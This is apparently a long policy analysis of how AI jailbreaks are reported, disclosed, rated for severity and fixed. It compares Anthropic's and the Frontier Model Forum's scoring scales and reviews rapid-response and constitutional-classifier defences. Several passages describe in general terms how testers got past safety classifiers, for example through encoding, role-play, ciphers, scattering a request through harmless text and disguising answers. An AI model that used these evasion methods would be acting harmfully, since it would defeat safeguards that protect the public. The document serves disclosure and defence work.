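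When companies do reply, they usually decide for themselves how serious the jailbreak is. They have a reason to play it down, since they advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetable for changes and don't promise to act. Researchers also have a reason to exaggerate, because a serious finding brings them more money and attention. Without an agreed standard, outsiders can't easily settle disputes such as the one SecurityWeek covered in June, when Anthropic rejected a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5.

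Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a published standard, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in public statistics. Anthropic has published a draft standard for cyber jailbreaks, which does part of what they propose. Under the draft, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get a lower severity score than the same jailbreak posted online, so a company that based rewards on the score could pay reporters less for keeping a jailbreak confidential.

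To look for signs that its reporting channel is failing, a company can measure how many reports never get a reply from a person, how long the others wait for one, and how often it learns of a jailbreak from social media instead of a report. Longpre and colleagues say some jailbreaks appear on social media because reporting channels are hard to find. Some jailbreakers would post even if the channel were easy to find, so the company could ask those who post whether they tried to report the jailbreak first.

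### Secrecy and publication

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous. Anyone who sees a working universal jailbreak on social media can use it until the company blocks it. The case for secrecy is especially strong in biology, because a company can't withdraw dangerous instructions that people copied before it blocked the jailbreak.

The two bounties impose more secrecy than this danger seems to require. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they take part, but they need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's terms from April made every prompt, answer, finding and communication confidential.

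These rules can stop a researcher from warning other developers. A participant in Anthropic's programme who finds that a jailbreak also works on Gemini would apparently need Anthropic's permission before telling Google, although the legal position is reportedly ambiguous. The rules also make it harder for the public to learn how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies fix them.

Some skilled testers may refuse to take part. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its faults, especially when the company may not pay. Users of the technology forum Hacker News mostly criticised the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one said that signing an agreement in this field was a lot to ask. These comments don't show how many good testers stay away. Anthropic has also acknowledged the risk that researchers without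 a legitimate, well-paid channel may sell their jailbreaks on the black market.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could tell governments and any other developers whose models have the same weakness. A general description might still help a skilled attacker rediscover the technique, so the period would need to be long enough for a real fix. In traditional software disclosure, this period is usually a few months.

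Anthropic's cyber programme already comes close to these terms. The authors think the company was more open in that programme because the US government had intervened over Fable 5's cyber abilities, not because biological jailbreaks are more serious. Another possible explanation is that biological instructions stay dangerous for a long time. That would justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but not permanently barring researchers from saying that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic had fixed it.

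### Getting the report to other developers

A company that receives a report can warn its competitors, and some companies have agreed on a way to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary arrangement from March 2025 for sharing information about jailbreaks and other flaws, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum limited it to serious risks, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and to its own members.

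The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists those members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for purposes such as improving safeguards and testing models. The Forum also set up legal protections for trade secrets and for compliance with competition law, because concerns about these could otherwise make companies reluctant to exchange information.

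How much the agreement has achieved is unclear. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* confirmed that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, but gave no figures for how many or how quickly. SpaceXAI isn't a member, so a jailbreak reported to OpenAI might never reach it through the agreement. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

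In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government about an event that meets a set threshold. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before it causes harm would usually fall under voluntary sharing. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. That is plausible, but the Forum represents companies that would have to obey such rules.

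Researchers can also report to an organisation that deals with many companies. CERT/CC, a US centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. It takes a report, contacts the affected companies, helps to arrange fixes and then publishes an advisory.

FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026, connects AI researchers to this system. It grew out of work on shared reporting and better protection for researchers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper with 34 authors, called for both. The tool's developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

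A researcher first answers a few questions about the type of problem and then sees only the fields that apply to it. Six fields are required. The tool turns the answers into a standard report that other software can read, and suggests developers, coordinating bodies and databases to send it to. The researcher chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it independently. If the problem involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs the researcher to the authorities instead of accepting the content.

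Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more without their tool. At launch, however, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains how CERT/CC handles a report. Specialists review it and, if they think it warrants further action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built products on their models, since a product can inherit a weakness from the model it uses. CERT/CC can also give the flaw a public identification number, as it does for software flaws. These numbers may suit jailbreaks less well, because the same technique can work on many models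 and change slightly each time somebody uses it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave see FLARE-AI as a first step towards an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. The clearing house would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer and relevant government body at the same time. Developers would have limited time to fix the problem, after which researchers could publish with credit. Developers would also pay into a fund for rewards. The clearing house would report how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

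A clearing house would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so thieves would target it. The authors want it to check the identity of everyone who submits one. Identity checks could reduce abuse, but they would exclude researchers who want to stay anonymous, which FLARE-AI allows. The clearing house would also need to be independent enough to resist pressure from the companies that fund its rewards. No software company can indefinitely suppress a finding reported through CERT/CC, and AI developers would have to accept the same condition.

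## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A clearing house needs a shared standard to grade every report the same way, and AI developers had none until 2026. They need one because reports arrive faster than anyone can investigate them. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* describes hundreds of submissions a month to that company's bounty programme alone.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has long rated the severity of flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10, so that software companies, their customers and regulators can discuss a flaw in the same terms. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber concludes in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* that jailbreaks need an equivalent, because developers have to choose which to deal with first.

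Ratings are useful to governments too. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that when the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious the reported jailbreak was. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale.

### Anthropic's draft scale

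Anthropic published its draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in July 2026. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). The assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures.

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of attack code. It gets the top score of 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and the output either matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws in a program and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find those two.

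Breadth is the number of targets, tasks and types of attack for which a technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters most when an attack has several steps, because a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them.

Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and how little skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a jailbreak into a working attack, assuming they already have the recipe. Capability gain concerns hacking skill instead, so a jailbreak that anyone can run may add nothing to what an expert hacker can already do.

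Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a level in between for techniques that testers can find with standard effort.

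If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding points is roughly like multiplying the underlying dangers. If each point multiplies the danger by b, and the four scores are g, r, w and d, then

danger ∝ b^(g + r + w + d) = b^g × b^r × b^w × b^d.

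In this formula, a capability gain of 0 multiplies the danger by 1, but it should reduce the danger to 0. Without the stopping rule, a well-known jailbreak that gave attackers no new capability could still have a high total score because of the other three measures.

The assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to require a response, such as one that reveals a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The assessor may also raise the level when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other unfixed ones. This rule prevents a company from lowering the level after adding up the points, although the company still chooses the points.

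Anthropic gives examples for both ends of the scale. According to Mitchell, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless example of SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases, is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials contain the same thing.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs, became public in December 2021. Anthropic's appendix describes three hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds this flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find it, so the jailbreak gives attackers something new and receives a more severe rating. In the third, set today, the model produces the same output, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

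This is sensible for a defender deciding what to fix today, because blocking the third jailbreak would not take anything away from attackers. But Log4Shell is an easy case, because its disclosure date is known and nobody disputes that scanners find it. Other capabilities may spread slowly, first in a model that only a few trusted partners can use, then in a paid product and finally in a free model that anyone can run at home. An assessor has to decide at which of these stages attackers already have the capability, and that decision may lower the rating by several levels.

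### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* called it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the framework. The two seem likely to share an origin, because Anthropic and the three large companies Quartz named as its partners all belong to the Forum.

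The Forum uses nearly the same four measures but scores each from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood.

| Measure | Anthropic's draft (July) | The Forum's framework (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output with severe consequences | 0: nothing beyond existing models or tools. 3: about what the model could do without safeguards |
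| Breadth, or scope | 0: one vulnerability. Higher: more targets and types of attack | 0: one action or target, with no way to adapt it. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Low: skilled prompting and many retries. High: works on the first or second try | 0: an expert has to steer it. 3: a novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0: months of specialist work, or kept confidential. Top: already public | 0: needs costly computing, special access or special equipment. 3: anyone can look it up |

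The Forum adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain acts as a floor and a ceiling, which presumably means a high gain limits how low the rating can go and a low gain limits how high. This extends Anthropic's stopping rule, which applies only when the gain is zero.

The criteria for the top capability gain score have also changed. In Anthropic's draft, the score depends on how much the output would help an expert, while in the Forum's version it depends on how close the jailbroken model comes to working as if it had no safeguards. For example, a jailbreak might remove all the safeguards from a model that is only slightly better at cyberattacks than free tools. Anthropic's draft would give this a low score because the attacker gains only a small advantage, whereas an assessor who applied the Forum's description literally could give it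 a 3.

The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### One finding on both scales

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a leading model to discover unknown flaws in widely used software and, separately, to write malware. No public tool does either as well, and the jailbroken model performs as it would without safeguards. The researcher spent months and a lot of computing power finding the jailbreak, has to guide the model through every attack, and has told only the developer.

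Four months later, someone else finds the technique and posts it online with a program that automates it. Two years after that, free tools can do everything the jailbroken model did.

| Stage | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Reported privately | Gain 4, breadth high, ease low, discoverability 0 | 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6 out of 12 |
| Posted with a program | Gain 4, the rest at or near the top: CJS-4 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 out of 12: critical |
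| Matched by free tools | Gain 0: CJS-0 | Gain 0, which holds down the rating whatever the other scores |

The private report is the hardest to rate. It totals 6 on the Forum's scale, but so would a jailbreak with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2 that offers attackers much less. The private one should probably rank higher, because a single leak could quickly make it critical. The Forum's floor for capability gain should raise its rating. Under Anthropic's draft, the assessor could raise the level because the model is finding unknown flaws in widely used software.

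A rating therefore needs a date, and the developer has to revisit it when a technique leaks or a new tool appears. A developer that never updated its first rating would have the jailbreak in the wrong place in its queue after four months.

### Who decides what other tools can do

Capability gain determines the result on both scales, and assessing it requires a comparison with other models and tools. To do this properly, the assessor would run the same task on each of them and publish the list of those tested. Companies already find part of this work difficult. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that it can be hard to set and evaluate thresholds for advanced cyber risks. Each company is mainly judging its own models when it does this, and judging other companies' models is presumably harder.

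Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It wants to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and it sees a benefit in letting the model find and fix the rest. If the company overestimates what other models can find, it will block too little and also underrate any jailbreak that gets past the classifiers.

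Jailbreaks that work on several models pose another problem. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* introduces an earlier scoring system, also based on CVSS, that rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on more models and more companies' products. A careless assessor using either of the newer scales could instead rate such a jailbreak as less severe. If one jailbreak works on five models, each developer could point out that the other four produce the same output and conclude that its own model adds nothing to what attackers can already do. All five would then give the jailbreak a low rating, even though it works across the industry. The simplest remedy is to compare what attackers can do with the jailbroken models to what they could do without that jailbreak, and to rate all five models together.

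Assessors also have to weigh help for experts against help for beginners. Under Anthropic's draft, they consider whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices", so a jailbreak that lets thousands of amateurs do what professionals already can should get a lower score for capability gain. That score may understate the danger if the number of attackers matters more than their skill. However, Mitchell reports that under the draft a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or money a harmful task requires.

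### When the rating falls and the harm does not

Both scales measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, which may be little even when the attack does a lot of damage. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell such attacks, so a jailbreak that offers nothing better scores 0. The victim suffers just as much, but the argument is that the attacker would have bought the service anyway.

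This is reasonable for a determined criminal, but weaker for a bored teenager who already has a chatbot account and would never have looked for a black-market seller. Strictly speaking, easier access is a gain over existing tools, but an assessor who looks only at the output will miss it.

Because the comparison moves, ratings are also a poor record of change over time. If leading models and free tools both became much better at cyberattacks every year but the gap between them stayed the same, jailbreaks would keep getting the same low score while the attacks they enabled became far more destructive. Tom's Hardware notes that a 0 in 2026 is unlikely to mean the same as a 0 in 2028. Tracking whether jailbreaks are becoming more dangerous would require a second record that describes, in absolute terms, what the output lets a person do.

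The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated 0 isn't necessarily harmless, and that companies should handle it through their usage policies and ordinary software security ratings. But a team with hundreds of reports is likely to leave the zeros until last. If every company does this on the grounds that attackers can go elsewhere, attackers will always have an alternative.

### Whether two raters would agree

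A common scale helps little if two people give the same jailbreak different ratings. Ease of use depends on who tries the jailbreak, since an experienced jailbreaker may succeed on the second attempt while a newcomer needs thirty. The Forum gives its top score for scope to jailbreaks that work for two "entirely unrelated" kinds of attack, and raters may disagree about whether finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it are unrelated. Discoverability depends on where the rater looks. Anybody watching only Reddit would have thought it hard to find the JailbreakHub prompts that users kept on Discord for months.

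Small disagreements between raters matter because the levels are so far apart. If each CJS level were four times as serious as the one below it, two raters who differed by two levels would disagree by a factor of sixteen about how serious a jailbreak is.

According to Kumari, the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. It could have two teams independently rate the same 50 jailbreaks and publish how often they agreed on each measure. A single overall figure would be misleading, because if 45 of the 50 were trivial, the teams could agree on all of those and none of the serious ones and still report 90% agreement.

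### Developers grading their own models

Developers have probably had more reason to play down jailbreaks of their own models since June, when one report led to the suspension of Fable 5. Moving the scale from Anthropic to the Forum only partly solves this problem. The Forum's executive director calls it "industry-supported" in *The AI Security Landscape*, and its six member companies make many of the models whose jailbreaks people will rate.

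Resilient Cyber compares this to the way some software companies run their own scoring systems for flaws, and would prefer the work to move to an organisation with a wider membership. Its first choice is OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a scoring system for AI flaws called AIVSS. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. The founders also include representatives of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but others come from US government agencies, a bank and a university, so no single industry would control the scale.

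Developers still have to take part, because they have information that outsiders lack. Giving the Forum's top score for capability gain requires comparing the jailbroken model with the same model running without safeguards, and usually only the developer can do that. It might work for the developer to propose a score and name the tools it used for comparison, and for an outside body with access to the model to check the result. This would also give substance to the right of appeal that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

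### What a score leaves out

Critics of CVSS complain that companies use it to decide what to fix, although it measures a flaw's severity without considering whether attackers are using the flaw or can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research suggesting that fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing them at random. Security teams now supplement CVSS scores with other measures, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

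The jailbreak scales have a similar gap, because they rate how easily attackers could get a technique (discoverability) but not whether anyone is using it. Providers can get some of this information from their own traffic. A jailbreak rated medium that has appeared on 300 accounts this week may deserve attention before one rated high that nobody has used.

The same jailbreak can also do different damage depending on what the model is connected to. A customer-service chatbot might only produce an embarrassing answer, while a model that can change a company's live systems could shut them down. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on consequences such as unauthorised access, not on the technique alone. A developer can't know how every customer has connected its model, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber points out that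 most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores in this way.

### Whether the scale would work for biology

Neither scale covers jailbreaks that help with biological weapons, and some parts of the scales would suit these jailbreaks better than others. Breadth would probably work well, since making a weapon takes many steps. But AI Frontiers warns that limited jailbreaks can be dangerous in high-risk fields, which is a reason not to let a low breadth score reduce the rating too much.

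Capability gain would be harder to transfer to biology. A tester can run attack code on an isolated computer and quickly see whether it works, but checking a biological protocol could require dangerous and possibly illegal laboratory work. The emphasis on experts may also be wrong, because the greater danger in biology might be a model that lets an untrained person do what a few specialists already can.

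In the Log4Shell example, publicity helped defenders as well as attackers, because defenders could then scan for the flaw and install a fix. Publishing a method for making a pathogen more dangerous doesn't protect anyone in the same way. If a biology jailbreak scored 0 because its method was already on the internet, the score would accurately reflect how little the jailbreak added, but the remaining danger could be much greater than it is for an old software flaw. 0DIN's experience also suggests that one set of measures won't fit every subject, since the company had to add seven attributes to its scoring system for kinds of harm that the original had missed.

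## Changing the defence after a new jailbreak

After rating a jailbreak, a developer has to choose a fix. The quickest fixes usually stop only the prompts the developer has already seen, while broader ones take longer to build and can affect more legitimate users. For a serious jailbreak, it makes sense to put a crude fix in place within hours and replace it when a better one is ready.

### Comparing the possible fixes

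| Fix | Likely time | What it stops | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Hours | The known prompt and close copies | Blocks harmless text that contains the same phrases |
| Changed system prompt | Hours | Attacks the model can recognise from the new instructions | Can alter answers to everyone's ordinary requests |
| Retrained classifier | A day to a few weeks | Many variants of a technique | More false alarms on subjects close to the forbidden one |
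| Further training of the model | Weeks or more | Potentially the technique in every product that uses the model | More refusals, or worse performance on other tasks |
| Weaker model for flagged requests | Hours to days, if a classifier already exists | The most capable help with requests the classifier flags | Worse answers for some legitimate users |
| Tighter access | About a day | Attackers outside the approved group | Shuts out legitimate users who lack approval |
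| Account ban | Minutes to hours | One account | Cuts off a customer if the suspicion is wrong |

These times are rough estimates for a provider that already has the staff and software it needs.

A text filter looks for particular words or patterns. A new instruction in the system prompt can cover more attacks, because the model can apply it to wording that nobody has seen before. But the jailbreak has already overridden the model's training, so it may override the new instruction too.

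Anthropic's early attempts to fix jailbreaks by training the model further were disappointing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that when they trained a model to refuse attacks that had succeeded, the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to code. They also replayed a sample of prompts written by outside testers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this to about 14%, adding a classifier on requests reduced it to 2%, and adding another on answers reduced it to 0.5%.

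The 16% is low, probably because the testers had changed many questions so much that they no longer asked for anything harmful. The testers attacked a model that already had refusal training, so the comparison may understate how well that training works against less skilled attackers.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model limits the harm to what that model can do, and legitimate users still get an answer. This works only if a classifier flags the request and the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. The researcher who studied bird flu with Claude deliberately chose two weaker models and still got some help from them.

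Tightening access and banning accounts do not stop the jailbreak from working. These measures are most useful while developers develop a fix, or when a technique looks so much like ordinary work that any filter would block too many legitimate users.

### Rapid response

A retrained classifier offers the best mix of speed and reach in the table, if a developer can train it on very few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*. They argued that efforts to build a model that resists every jailbreak had gone badly, because people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. They proposed rapid response instead, in which developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed and try to block a whole class of them soon after seeing a few examples.

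When the defender observes a successful jailbreak, a language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues call this "jailbreak proliferation" and attempted it 1,000 times for each attack strategy. The defender then adapts the defence using these new prompts and harmless requests.

To measure the result, the team built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark with six attack strategies: rewriting a prompt automatically until it works, hiding a request inside another task, redefining when the model should refuse, filling the prompt with examples of compliance, steering the model gradually over several turns, and using ciphers. For each strategy, the team prepared familiar attacks, which applied the observed strategy to new requests, and altered attacks, which changed the strategy itself. An altered cipher attack,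 for example, used a code that the defender had not seen. The team used altered attacks to simulate how people modify a jailbreak after a provider blocks it.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of adapting the defence:

| Method | How it uses the examples | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Very good on familiar attacks, much worse on altered ones |
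| Fine-tuned input classifier | The defender retrains the classifier that reads requests | Best on both |
| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical model sorts prompts by numbers that represent their meaning | Much worse on altered attacks than on familiar ones |
| Examples for the classifier | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks beside each new request | Held up better on altered attacks than the text patterns did |
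| Defensive prompt | The system adds protective text to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from more variants |

Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned input classifier reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on altered ones. These figures are averages over GPT-4o and two small open models. At those rates, an attack that had worked half the time would work 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and 3.2% in an altered form. The figure for altered attacks is more useful to a provider, because attackers are likely to change their prompts.

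Much of the fine-tuned classifier's success came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained it on the observed examples alone, familiar and altered attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 attempts at variants per strategy, that rate fell to about 1.3%. More variants only roughly halved the success rate against the text patterns and the embedding classifier. Fine-tuning probably benefited more because it changes how the classifier processes a prompt, so the classifier can learn what many different-looking attacks have in common, whereas a text pattern can only match surface features. The quality of the variants mattered less than their number, although using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write them cut the remaining success rate against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%.

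All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, which the team took from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. Fine-tuning increased them least, partly because the team had adjusted the classifier to keep its original refusal rate. Peng and colleagues point out that the original classifier had probably not been trained on WildChat, whereas the fine-tuned one was trained on harmless requests from it. With a different mix of users, refusals could increase more.

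The benchmark also starts after the defender has found the jailbreak. In practice, finding it may take much longer than retraining, especially if a skilled attacker keeps it private. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits misuse that requires many exchanges, because the provider has time to intervene. It is a poor sole defence where one answer could do great damage. They also warn that attackers who know how the system adapts might design attacks around it. The altered attacks in the benchmark don't test this, because the researchers fixed them in advance.

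### Constitutional Classifiers

Rapid response begins with an observed attack, but a provider can also train classifiers on a description of what it wants to block. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that set out harmful and harmless kinds of content. Their example for chemical weapons lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless.

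A language model without safety training turns these rules into thousands of requests and answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team adds harmless requests written by contractors and uses the whole collection to train an input classifier and an output classifier. After each word or part of a word the model writes, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer before it is finished.

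A classifier may stop an answer only after the answer has become harmful. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and found that this had happened in 117 of them (1.17%).

The written rules also make updates faster, because the developer can edit them when a new threat appears and generate new training examples without waiting to collect real ones. This complements rapid response, since the rules mostly describe subjects and the observed jailbreaks show how people disguise requests about them.

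#### Tests of the first generation

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and 183 actively took part. Over two months they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a model without safeguards.

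None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of the unprotected model, though nine answered more than six at that level. At detail similar to that model's, no single report answered more than five, but one participant reached six by combining several reports. The classifiers therefore stopped universal jailbreaks in this test while letting through a good deal of partial information. The scores probably overstate what attackers got, because in many of the best reports participants exploited the grading by asking milder versions of the questions or getting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

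This early version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and would have been useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a less restrictive version focused on chemical weapons and tested it on 10,000 synthetic attacks. The attack success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

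These results come from two different systems, though people sometimes quote them as if they came from one. The system that human testers attacked for 3,000 hours refused 44% of traffic. The practical version refused almost nothing, but it had been tested only against automated attacks, and a person who studies a defence for weeks can find weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts misses.

In a public demonstration that began on 3 February 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited anyone to try to get a protected version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Together, the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The successful attacks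 used familiar techniques such as encoding, role-play and disguised wording.

Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and retrained against what it found. The demonstration therefore tested the classifiers without rapid response, and they lasted less than a week with hundreds of people trying to break them and a cash prize on offer.

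#### The 2026 successor

Further testing by Anthropic found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer could not interpret it. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another reduced it only to 49%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* interprets this difference as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

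The team replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but needed 50% more computation than the original pair of classifiers. The team then reduced the computation by putting a light classifier in front, which they later replaced with a probe that reads the protected model's internal signals. The model produces these signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. On one open model, the team calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

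| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

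A serious jailbreak here means one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants found one serious jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing the last system, and no participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

The large fall in cost is plausible. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

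The improvement in robustness is harder to judge, because testers found so few jailbreaks. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have expected to find 1.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on the last system, so finding only one is weak evidence that the probe helped. There is better evidence that the newer designs are more robust than the original. Testers found eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts on the newer designs combined, less than half the original rate. But Anthropic changed the rewards and questions between some rounds, and attempts by the same person are not independent. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

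Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation, which refused 0.38% of the small sample in Sharma's study. The successor study also measured the original design on production traffic, where it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. Its rate of one request in 2,000 is still low, and a developer might reasonably accept the small increase in return for the much lower cost.

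The probe and the separate classifier also share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do, so the final system averages their scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each request or answer a score, and the provider blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and also blocks more harmless work. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 20 are harmful, and its classifier performs as follows:

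| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 20 | – |
| 0.7 | 16 | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 1,000 | 450 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

Each step down catches fewer additional attacks at a higher price. To choose a threshold t, the provider has to decide how many blocked harmless requests are as bad as one missed attack. If that number is M, the provider wants the threshold with the lowest total cost:

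C(t) = M × missed(t) + blocked(t).

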